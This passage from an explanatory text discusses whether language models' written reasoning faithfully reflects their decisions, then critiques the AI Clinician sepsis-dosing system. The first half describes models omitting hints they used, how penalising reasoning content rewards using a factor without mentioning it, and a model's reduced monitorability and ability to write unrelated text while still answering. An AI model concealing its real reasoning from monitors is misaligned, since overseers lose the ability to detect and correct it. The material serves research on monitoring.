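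Few clinics employ 136 nurses, but several clinics could share a test, or each nurse could do half the cases with explanations and half without. Having each nurse do both removes differences between people from the comparison, but the order can affect the results. Nurses who start with explanations may remember what they learned, while the others get practice before they see any. A small clinic could also test only for large effects. If explanations raised accuracy from 25% to 50%, about a dozen nurses in each group would be enough.

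## Judging the written reasoning of language models

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose the clinic gives such a model a patient's record and appointment notes and asks whether to phone her. The model writes that she missed last week's session, that earlier calls brought her back, and that a call is therefore worthwhile. This reasoning is in plain language and needs no separate explanation method, but it may not be a true account of how the model reached its recommendation, even though a nurse would naturally read it as one. The training behind such text mostly rewards good answers, and text can help a model reach a good answer without accurately describing how it did so.

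### How reinforcement learning shapes the text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is a neural network that gives every possible token a probability. The network first learns to predict existing text. Reinforcement learning then adjusts it, using rewards from two main sources.

One source is human preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same request, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts the raters' choices:

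$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 73%. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly. The reward function is itself a black box, and nobody can state its weights the way the clinic can state that a call subtracts 2 points.

The other source is answers that a computer can check, such as the solution to a maths problem or a program that has to pass tests. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how models trained this way learn to try different strategies and notice their own mistakes in a long written "chain of thought". Writing helps because each token gives the network another round of computation, and the model can use what it has already written.

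If the reward depends only on the answer, two pieces of reasoning that lead to the same answer earn the same reward, even if only one describes how the model reached that answer. One would therefore expect the written reasoning to be most informative on hard problems, where the model needs the intermediate steps, and least informative on easy ones.

Reasoning that a model writes before answering can influence the answer but doesn't have to. A model can also justify an answer after giving it, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats these justifications separately because they cannot have influenced the answer.

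### Three ways for the text to mislead

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways in which written reasoning can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test:

| Problem | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | The prompt already settles the answer, and the text supplies plausible reasons for it | Add a hint that changes the answer, and check whether the text mentions it |
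| Scaffolding | The model needs the extra computation, but the words do not describe it | Shorten the text or insert mistakes, and check whether the answer changes |
| Hidden content | The choice or order of words carries information that a reader cannot see | Paraphrase the text, and check whether the model does worse |

A model could pass one test and fail another. For example, if a mistake in its written reasoning changes the answer, the model was using that reasoning, but it could still have left out a hint that also influenced the answer.

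### Do models mention the hints they use?

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the best-known test of the first kind. In such tests, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question without help, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the hint is a sentence that attributes the new answer to a Stanford professor. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In Chen and colleagues' tests, reasoning models revealed the hint in only 1% to 20% of such cases, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026).

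The clinic could run the same test on 1,000 records for which the model recommends no call, adding to each a note in which the head nurse suggests a call. Suppose the recommendation changes for 200 patients and the reasoning mentions the note for 40 of them, a disclosure rate of 20%. Language models do not always give the same answer twice, so the clinic should also run the records again without the note. If 50 recommendations change anyway, the note accounts for only about 150 of the 200 changes, and the disclosure rate could be as high as 27% (40 of 150).

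*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, the head nurse's note might lead the model to look more closely at the record, where it finds a missed session that justifies a call. The reasoning would then be accurate but incomplete. The text can also mention a hint that had no influence. The objection is a fair criticism of treating every omission as a false statement. It matters less to a patient who wants to contest the decision, because the decision would have been different without the note, and she could not learn that from the text.

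Later results vary widely between models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 study by Young of 12 models with public parameters. Their faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method predicted it better than model size did. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an earlier comparison in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models, although it used only one kind of hint. A clinic therefore can't use a rate measured on one model to decide how far to trust another model's reasoning.

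### Does the text help anyone predict the model?

Hint tests look for failures. Mayne's group instead measured how much an explanation helps an observer, in the same spirit as asking nurses to predict the system's next recommendation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models descriptions of people and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to leave. Five other language models then had to predict what each model would answer about a similar person who differed in one or two facts. They predicted once with the model's explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

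$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy of the predictions. If explanations raised nurses' accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain would be $0.05/0.20$, or 25%.

Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations contained some true information about how it decides. The results were similar for written reasoning and the explanations users see. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that gave the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that the explanations draw on something an outside observer cannot work out from the answer.

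But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. But it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

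Mayne and colleagues found little sign that models mainly conceal their use of sensitive facts such as race. When the task was to predict someone's income, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common if the two people being compared differed in education, but no more common if they differed in race, sex or age. The models seem to have trouble describing how they weigh the facts that matter most. This makes deliberate concealment somewhat less of a worry, but it does not help a patient who receives a misleading explanation.

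The predictors were language models, so the experiment does not show that a nurse would benefit as much. She might miss a detail that a model notices, or know enough about the patients to predict well without an explanation.

Larger models may be better at this, up to a point. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own classification of it would change, and checked whether it did. Each doubling in size raised the success rate by 12 percentage points. That trend cannot continue indefinitely, since a model that succeeds 40% of the time would reach 100% after five doublings. Mayne and colleagues found a similar rise within one family of open models but no clear trend among commercial ones. They suggest that size stops mattering once a model is moderately capable.

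### How training can change the text but not the behaviour

Suppose the clinic does not want its language model to use patients' income when deciding whom to phone. Staff notice that the model's reasoning sometimes mentions income, so they deduct 0.3 points from the reward whenever it does. The model earns 0.9 points on average if it uses income and 0.8 if it doesn't.

| Behaviour | Reward before the deduction | Reward after the deduction |
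|---|---|---|
| Uses income and mentions it | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Does not use income | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Uses income without mentioning it | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The model gained nothing by leaving income out of the text before the change, but now it would earn the most reward by using income without mentioning it. The reasoning would look better, and the clinic would lose its evidence of the problem. Davies and Bearman, citing experiments by Baker and colleagues, warn that penalising particular content in the reasoning creates this kind of pressure. The clinic would do better not to penalise the text, and instead to test the model's behaviour by changing the income in a record and checking whether the recommendation changes.

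Rewarding only correct answers avoids this pressure, but it may not preserve faithfulness. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 experiment in which such training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy stayed the same. It concludes that these rewards "actively encourage unfaithful reasoning", which overstates the result. The drop shows that the reward didn't protect faithfulness, but unfaithful text may not have earned more than faithful text.

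OpenAI had reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. It found that models that reasoned at greater length were easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to make monitoring meaningfully harder. Its later findings about GPT-6 Astra made that conclusion look less secure.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September 2026 when the company released GPT-6 Astra, acknowledged that the model's "monitorability" was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, defines the term as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The monitor is usually another language model. Monitorability is related to faithfulness but differs from it, because reasoning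 can be true and still omit information the monitor needs.

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was often short or empty, and it left out or weakened the evidence that monitors look for. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, much, but not all, of the difference disappeared. In one test on health questions, researchers added a patient's opinion to see whether it influenced the answer. Astra's answers shifted, but its reasoning gave seemingly independent grounds for them. Its final answers mentioned the added information more often than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, even though its reasoning showed less of the opinion's influence.

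Astra can also do much more without any written reasoning. OpenAI mentions evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute which suggest that the length of the tasks it can complete this way, measured by how long a person would need, may have grown about tenfold.

In a further test, models had to follow an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. In one example, the instruction was to think about anything except the question, which was to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse". Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. The example shows that a correct answer can follow unrelated text. It isn't evidence that Astra disguises its reasoning in normal use, because the model was following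 an instruction.

OpenAI does not yet know why this ability increased during reinforcement learning when it had not done so in earlier models. It is "quite confident" that changes to the model's architecture are not responsible. Press reports had suggested that Astra uses a "looped" design, which repeats some of its computation before writing the next token and so needs less text. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts said they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

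OpenAI is also "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct pressure from grading the reasoning. This is weaker than saying that no automated grader ever saw the reasoning, and it does not rule out indirect pressure. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training it to give smooth, confident answers could make its reasoning smoother too.

### What developers disclose about rewards

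A developer can expose a model's reasoning to its graders by accident, even when it intends to keep them separate. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of the reasoning to the reward function while it was training Claude Mythos. The error also affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed a smaller amount. Outsiders know about this only because Anthropic published it, and nobody has shown how much it changed the models' reasoning.

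Language model developers disclose little by the standard that the clinic had to meet for its reward function. The section on data and training in Astra's system card states that OpenAI used diverse datasets, filtered them to reduce personal information, and used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason. It doesn't give the reward function or say who compared answers, what instructions they had, or how much weight their preferences had relative to checkable results. Those preferences affect what the model learns, just as the penalty for a call does in the clinic's reward function. If raters favour answers that sound certain, the model will learn to sound certain, including when a patient asks about her treatment.

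Developers disclose more about finished models. Davies and Bearman audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in late 2026 and found that all three fully report how much a monitor gains from reading the reasoning. All three report only partially on four other points:

- whether outsiders can see the full reasoning and relevant details of the architecture
- how readable the reasoning is
- how faithful it is
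- how much harmful behaviour the monitors miss

The companies measure these things differently, so their figures are hard to compare. OpenAI has released test data and code, and comparison would be easier if others used them.

Davies and Bearman mostly avoided asking about the causes of poor monitorability, such as rewards that depend on the reasoning. They argue that companies are unlikely to reveal commercially sensitive details of their training, and that outsiders often could not verify the companies' claims. These concerns are realistic, but a developer could answer some questions without revealing much. It could state whether any part of the reward depended on the content or length of the reasoning, what share of training this affected, and how it checked. An auditor with access to the training logs could confirm the answers.

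### Reading the network instead of the text

Nobody can follow how a large language model turns a conversation into the next token, so its policy is not interpretable. Written reasoning would make it partly interpretable if the model had to write out the steps that led to its answer, because a reader could then check each one. Davies and Bearman describe a proposal by Greenblatt and colleagues that developers report "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest computation a model can do without a readable intermediate step. A model with greater opaque serial depth can leave more of its reasoning out of the text.

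Researchers can instead examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from the input to the next token. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect whether the activations contain particular information. A probe might detect a patient's income in the activations of the clinic's model even when income never appears in the written reasoning. This would not establish that income affected the recommendation. To test that, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes, just as they have to move the bricks in Breakout to test an interpretation of a saliency map.

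OpenAI lists activation monitoring among several alternatives it is investigating, and says there is "real uncertainty" about whether these efforts will preserve its confidence in monitoring. For now, such methods can show that a text has left something out, but they do not supply an account that a patient could use in its place.

### Evidence or explanation?

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues called the chance to monitor written reasoning "new and fragile". The evidence that such monitoring is useful is mainly empirical. In OpenAI's tests, monitors with access to the reasoning did substantially better than those with access only to actions. OpenAI also believes its monitoring, had it been running, would probably have caught the agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, although nobody can test that now. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated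 text. When a task is hard enough to require written steps, those steps still tend to be visible.

Barez and colleagues' 2025 paper *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* takes the opposing view, that readers trust text more than they should when it reads like an explanation. The hint experiments and the sunlit desk example support this. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* also cites work in which models' answers were already settled before they wrote any reasoning.

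The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest, because they concern different uses. An auditor who reads the reasoning behind thousands of decisions can learn a lot from it even if some of it is false. A patient reads only one explanation and cannot tell whether it is false. If 7% of explanations were highly misleading, roughly the rate Mayne and colleagues found for leading models, 70 of the clinic's 1,000 patients would get one.

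A language model's written reasoning may be least reliable when the decision is about people. A capable model can decide whether to phone a patient without writing anything down, so the decision does not have to depend on the written reasoning. Even clear written reasoning therefore does not meet the explainability criterion by itself.

The clinic could still use the model's written explanation as a first draft. If the model writes that it recommends a call because the patient missed a session, the clinic can change the attendance entry in her record and run the model ten times on each version. If the model recommends a call nine times when she missed the session and once when she took part, the explanation is accurate enough to send. If the recommendation hardly changes, the clinic has to look for the real reason before telling her anything.

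A simpler system would use the language model only to extract facts from the appointment notes, such as whether the patient attended, and then apply the rule "call only the lapsed" to decide whom to call. A nurse could check the facts against the notes, and nobody would need to know whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

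## Applying the criteria to drug dosing in sepsis

Sepsis is an infection that has led to life-threatening organ failure, and a badly chosen dose can kill the patient. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional treatment, in which doctors aim for a mean blood pressure above 65 mmHg and give fluid through a vein, usually at least 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight, or 2.1 litres for a 70-kilogram person. If the pressure stays too low, they add vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Doctors disagree about how much of each to give, because too much fluid is also harmful.

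### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, presented an agent that learned doses of both treatments from hospital records, without experimenting on patients. They trained it on records from a Boston teaching hospital, which supplied 17,083 admissions in all, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units in the United States.

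- **State.** The researchers summarised 48 facts about each patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, in four-hour steps over up to 72 hours. An algorithm sorted these summaries into 750 groups of similar ones, and the group is the state.
- **Action.** There are five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, which makes 25 combinations.
- **Reward.** The agent earns 100 points if the patient is alive after 90 days and loses 100 if the patient dies. It earns nothing in between, and the discount factor is 0.99 per step.
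- **Learning.** The researchers counted how often each treatment led from one group to another and used the counts as transition probabilities. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. A computer then improved the policy step by step until no change of treatment in any state raised its value.

The AI Clinician was chosen from 500 versions, each built with a different grouping of patients, because it had the best cautious estimate of its value. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. In the test data, patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under its policy.

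The researchers estimated the value of the doctors' policy at 56.9 points and the AI Clinician's at 84.5. They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones. They called for clinical trials, and *AI Clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients* (2018) reported that the team planned to run them in UK hospitals and commercialise the system.

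Converting the points to death rates shows roughly how large the claimed improvement was. If a stay lasts 14 steps, about the average in the Boston data, discounting reduces a survivor's 100 points to about 87. The doctors' 56.9 points then correspond to a death rate of about 17%, close to the 16.4% of test patients who actually died in hospital. The AI Clinician's 84.5 points correspond to a death rate between 1% and 2%, or 8% without discounting, which is still only half the actual rate. Better doses of two treatments seem unlikely to achieve this, so the estimation method deserves a close look.

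### Why estimates from past records can mislead

Researchers who want to know how a new policy would perform, but may not try it on patients, have to estimate its value from records that doctors' decisions produced. This is called off-policy evaluation. The AI Clinician's researchers used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends:

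$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat{V} = \frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $\pi_e$ is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment patient $i$ received at step $t$, $\pi_b$ is the probability that doctors would choose it, and $R_i$ is the patient's discounted reward. Suppose a stay has two steps and the new policy always chooses the treatment it recommends, while doctors choose that treatment 50% of the time in the first state and 20% in the second. If the patient received the recommended treatment both times, the patient's weight is $1/(0.5 \times 0.2) = 10$. If the doctors chose a different treatment at either step, the weight is zero.

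Few patients pass this filter. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues trained a similar policy on the same Boston database. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. These patients were not typical, as their stays averaged 3.7 steps, against 13 for all patients. A policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment still gave only 167 patients a weight above zero. Even if doctors followed a recommendation two times in three, independently at each step, they would follow every recommendation in a 13-step stay only 0.5% of the time.

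The researchers who developed the AI Clinician assumed that their policy would depart from its own recommendation 1% of the time, so that no record would have a weight of exactly zero. If that 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 treatments, a single disagreement between doctor and policy still makes a record's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would. The estimate therefore still depends mainly on patients whose doctors agreed with the policy almost every time.

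The filter can also select healthier patients. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients are mildly ill, get no drugs, and have a death rate of 5%, while the other 40 are severely ill, get drugs, and have a death rate of 40%, so 19% die overall. Evaluating a policy of never giving drugs can use only the records of the 60 untreated patients, so the policy appears to cut the death rate from 19% to 5%. In one of Gottesman and colleagues' tests, never treating anybody came out best of all the policies they compared.

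Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed the same problem in the 2018 paper. In that paper's chart of the 500 versions, a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' policy.

The finding that mortality was lowest when patients received the recommended doses is no more reliable. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses, and the curve was lowest where the gap was zero. The curves for a policy that picks treatments at random and for one that never treats showed a similar dip, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will tend to match the doses given to patients who survive.

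### What the authors replied

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues answered that they had published a proof of concept, which was "nowhere near ready as a medical device". They also objected, fairly, that Jeter and colleagues had tried to reproduce their work with newly written code, one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones, and 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. The results of that attempt are therefore weak evidence of how the original system would have treated anyone.

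The AI Clinician's researchers agreed that the evaluation method is misleading for a policy of giving no drugs, because it then counts only the healthiest patients. They denied that this bias explains their own result, since the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. Their reply answers the charge that the system scored well only by withholding drugs, but it doesn't address the problem of small numbers, which affects any policy that often departs from what doctors do. Three of the researchers, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, had co-authored the paper that reported this problem.

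The reply also defended the transition probabilities. In 2.5 million simulated stays, 22.47% of patients died, compared with 22.5% in the data. But the simulated patients received the treatments that doctors usually give. The test therefore shows that the model can reproduce mortality under existing practice, but not whether it can predict what would happen under different doses. The recommendations depend on those predictions.

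### Odd doses where data are thin

Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat such patients aggressively, and many of them die anyway. The records contain almost nobody who was that ill and went untreated, so they provided no evidence that withholding treatment was worse, and the agent selected an option with unknown results over one with known bad results.

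Jeter and colleagues published the record of one patient whose blood pressure stayed below 65 for much of a 15-hour period, during which their re-created agent recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected that one selected patient, treated by a different model, proves nothing about theirs. They also pointed out that the patient's doctors had hardly raised the vasopressor dose during more than ten hours of very low pressure, so the record may have left something out.

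To guard against untested treatments, the AI Clinician could choose only among those that doctors had given in at least five cases. This is weak protection, because if five patients get a treatment and all survive, the true death rate could still be as high as 45%. According to the 2019 reply, in 513 of the 750 states the recommended treatment was one that more than 5% of patients had received. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, it was rarer.

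Gottesman and colleagues recommend limiting a learned policy to treatments with enough data and keeping it close to what doctors already do. They also suggest offering doctors several options instead of one, which would let more past patients count towards the evaluation. This means giving up on finding a radically better treatment in old records, but they argue that finding one was never realistic.

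### Transparency: what the reward and the records leave out

The AI Clinician was unusually open for a medical system. The paper gives the reward, the discount factor, the definition of the states and the reasons for excluding patients. The team also published its code, although Jeter and colleagues asked for it in October 2018 and received a link only in February 2019. Imperial College London, where much of the team worked, says on its code page that it cannot share the patient data. Researchers can apply for access to the Boston database, but only part of the second database is public.

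Disclosing the reward shows what it leaves out. Every survivor counts for 100 points, including one who leaves hospital with permanent organ damage. The second database did not record survival after 90 days, so the test used survival until discharge, a different goal.

Jeter and colleagues wanted the reward to include short-term goals too, especially blood pressure, because otherwise the agent might not learn what the drugs do from hour to hour. Komorowski and colleagues replied that treatments which improve blood pressure or urine output can worsen survival, and that patients care about survival. Komorowski and colleagues have the better argument about the goal, but a reward that arrives only at the end of a stay makes credit assignment harder, and is a large part of why evaluation needs whole stays that match the agent's policy.

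The records leave out more information than the reward does. A doctor may raise a dose because a patient looks sicker than their measurements indicate. If nobody records this impression, the higher dose will appear to cause the deaths that follow. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can confirm a database contains every such factor, so researchers have to ask doctors what is missing.

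Timing also distorts the data. The database lists laboratory results under the time when staff took the sample, so the AI Clinician could use some results before any doctor could have seen them. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged this in their 2018 paper. Four-hour steps can also make cause and effect appear reversed. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and recovers with a vasopressor within one step, the summary of that step may show a patient with normal pressure who received the drug, and the agent could learn to give it to people who do not need it. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours is coarse and called it a compromise with the available data. Researchers were still examining the choice in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025).

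An agent's recommendations also depend on which actions it can choose. When Gottesman and colleagues trained an agent that could only decide whether to put patients on a breathing tube, it chose the tube far more often than doctors did. The excess disappeared once the agent could also give fluids and vasopressors. It had been choosing the tube for patients who needed more care because it had no other treatment to give. The AI Clinician controls fluids and vasopressors but not antibiotics or ventilation, so it could be recommending vasopressors for some patients who need a treatment it cannot choose.

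### Interpretability: can a doctor follow 750 groups?

The AI Clinician's policy is a table rather than a neural network. It has one line for each of the 750 states, so a doctor who knows a patient's state can look up the dose. To find the state by hand, she would have to compare 48 facts about the patient with the averages for each state, a total of 36,000 comparisons. At five seconds each, they would take 50 hours, but the next dose is due in four hours.

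A computer can assign the state instantly, but the doctor would still not know what it means. "State 517" is not a diagnosis, and the patients in it may resemble one another in ways unrelated to the dose. The doctor can therefore read which dose the policy recommends for each state, but cannot interpret the state itself. The rule "call only the lapsed" has the same problem when a network decides who has lapsed. In sepsis dosing, assigning the state involves nearly all of the medical judgement.

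The grouping is also partly arbitrary. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups five times, changing only the random starting point. The treatments recommended in the later runs matched those from the first only 26% of the time. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. If two equally reasonable groupings lead to different doses for the same patient, a doctor who studied one of them closely would mainly be learning patterns that arose by chance. The AI Clinician used 750 groups and may have been more stable, but its researchers also had to choose among 500 groupings.

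Komorowski and colleagues called their system "clinically interpretable" because the patient variables that best predicted its decisions made medical sense. To identify these variables, they trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict whether the AI Clinician would give a drug, then ranked the variables by their importance to the prediction. This ranking is a post-hoc explanation of the policy as a whole and does not make the policy itself interpretable.

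Jeter and colleagues objected that the ranking gives no information about individual doses, and the authors agreed. However, the critics were wrong to claim that the rankings for the doctors and the AI Clinician should have been essentially identical. The two policies make different decisions, so different facts may well predict those decisions.

A designer could try to copy the table into a short decision tree. Using VIPER to do this would be risky, because its weights depend on Q-values, which are least reliable for treatments that doctors rarely gave. A tree that used familiar facts, such as blood pressure and the amount of fluid already given, would at least let doctors notice a rule that withholds treatment from the sickest patients.

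### Explainability: what reason does a doctor receive?

The 2018 system supplies a recommended dose of each treatment, its estimated value and the general ranking of facts, but doctors cannot use these to see why a particular patient should get that dose. With a discount factor of 0.99, a value of 70 instead of 60 means a somewhat better chance of survival, but the doctor cannot see whether the difference is based on 500 earlier patients or six.

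A more useful explanation would describe the evidence. With invented numbers, it might read: "In 240 earlier records like this one, doctors gave this dose 12 times. Three of those patients died, compared with 70 of the other 228." The death rates are 25% and 31%, but with only 12 cases, the first has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. The doctor would see that the evidence is weak and could ask whether the 12 patients were healthier to begin with.

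Even this would be incomplete, because the Q-value also assumes that doctors will follow the system's later recommendations, whereas the 12 patients received whatever treatment their doctors chose next. Sun and colleagues' method comes closer to building such reasons into the policy itself, because it bases each decision on a small set of past cases.

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how doctors respond to sepsis recommendations, describes the influence of treatments on individual outcomes as "largely unknowable". A truthful explanation of a dose can therefore be based on evidence about what happened to similar patients, but not on what the drug will do for the patient being treated. Doctors would face the same limit if they explained the dose to the patient's family, who are more likely than the patient to ask.

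### What has followed since 2018

Later researchers changed the reward, the evaluation and the scope of the question. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) combined learning with a model of the heart and circulation and accounted for uncertainty. It reported no off-policy estimate, on the grounds that an agent that never treated critical patients could score very well. This position is consistent, but without some other test, readers cannot tell whether the new policy is better than doctors' decisions.

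Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, built a reward from the main factors that contribute to death and the indicators used in treatment guidelines. This reward gives the agent feedback during the patient's stay, but it also reintroduces the risk Komorowski and colleagues warned about, that good values on such measures may not mean the patient survives.

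*Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) supplements patient records with estimates of what would have happened under treatments the patients did not receive. In a simulation with 1,000 patients and perfect estimates, the effective sample size was 994, and the method ranked policies almost exactly in the right order. This shows how much the missing information matters, but in practice the estimates would have to come from people or models that can be wrong.

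In 2025, Kalimouttou and colleagues published a reinforcement learning study in *JAMA* on when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor, in septic shock. A decision about one drug should leave many more matching records than a choice among 25 combinations. But in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues placed the study in the same tradition of retrospective evaluation. Eight years after the AI Clinician, they still considered it unclear whether such systems would improve decisions in practice.

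### What doctors do with the advice

A doctor can accept a recommendation, ignore it or use part of it, so the quality of the recommendation alone does not determine what happens to the patient. An explanation does harm if it persuades more doctors to follow bad advice. Sivaraman and colleagues criticise earlier work for measuring whether doctors accept advice regardless of whether the advice is good. Their criticism covers a 2023 experiment by Nagendran and colleagues on how recommendations with explanations affect prescribing.

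Their own system does not use reinforcement learning. For each patient, it finds the 100 most similar records, calculates the death rate under each of 12 treatment plans, and recommends the plan with the lowest rate. The average plan has only about eight records, so one additional death raises its estimated risk by 12 percentage points.

In the past records of 6,928 test patients, the advice had a higher estimated value overall than the doctors' decisions, by 2.97 points (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). This advantage disappeared in complex cases where the plausible treatments differed widely or where many organ systems gave abnormal results. These estimates also come from weighted importance sampling, so they have the weaknesses described above.

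The researchers then tested 228 US intensive care doctors between October and December 2025. Each doctor read four to six descriptions of complex patients and chose each patient's treatment for the next four hours from 14 to 16 options. Five experienced specialists had already rated every option without seeing the system's output, and the top-rated options counted as optimal. The researchers randomly assigned each doctor one of three kinds of advice and withheld it for one case, to see how doctors decided alone.

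| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. Their lead of 9 percentage points over unaided doctors was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), so the experiment does not establish that the advice helped.

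More surprisingly, doctors who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself. Many of them adjusted it. When the advice was poor, 38.8% chose a treatment one step away from the recommended one, such as the same amount of fluid with a different level of vasopressor, compared with 25.5% of unaided doctors. This increase could be due to chance, but such adjustments became less common when the advice was good, and the difference between the two effects was clearly significant. One doctor wrote that the system "made me spend more time thinking about the patient".

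Doctors who saw the system's advice did not reliably reject it when it was bad. Of these doctors, 26.8% chose exactly the recommended treatment, compared with 8.0% of unaided doctors, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. When the system wrongly advised against good treatments, the share of doctors who chose one of them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

The experiment compared forms of advice but did not test advice with a reason against advice without one, so it cannot show whether explaining a dose would have helped. It does count against the idea that showing doctors more options is enough to improve their decisions. The evidence is also limited because most of the doctors were academics, the cases were deliberately difficult, and the outcome was a panel's rating rather than patient survival.

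### An assessor's verdict

Dosing in sepsis fails the first condition for relying on testing alone, because one mistake can do serious harm. An assessor would therefore have to examine all three criteria, and might judge the 2018 AI Clinician as follows:

| Criterion | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Largely met for a research system. The reward, methods and code are public, but part of the data is not. | For hospital use: a list, drawn up with doctors, of what the records omit, and a log of every policy version and recommendation |
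| Interpretability | Not met. The table is readable, but the states have no clear medical meaning. | Doctors can predict the dose for new patients, and a fresh grouping leads to nearly the same doses |
| Explainability | Not met. The ranking of facts describes the whole policy, not one patient's dose. | A reason for each dose that passes intervention tests and helps doctors reject bad advice more often than they do without it |

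Meeting these criteria would not show that the doses are good. The system's claimed advantage over doctors is unproven, and a better estimate from old patient records could provide only part of the missing evidence. An assessor should ask how many patients effectively contribute to the estimate, and should reject any evaluation method that also gives a high score to a policy of never treating anyone.

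The next step would be to run the system silently alongside doctors, using only information available at the time, and have specialists review the cases where it disagrees with them. If that went well, a randomised trial could compare doctors with and without the recommendations. The trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 18%.

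## Deriving design principles from the criticisms

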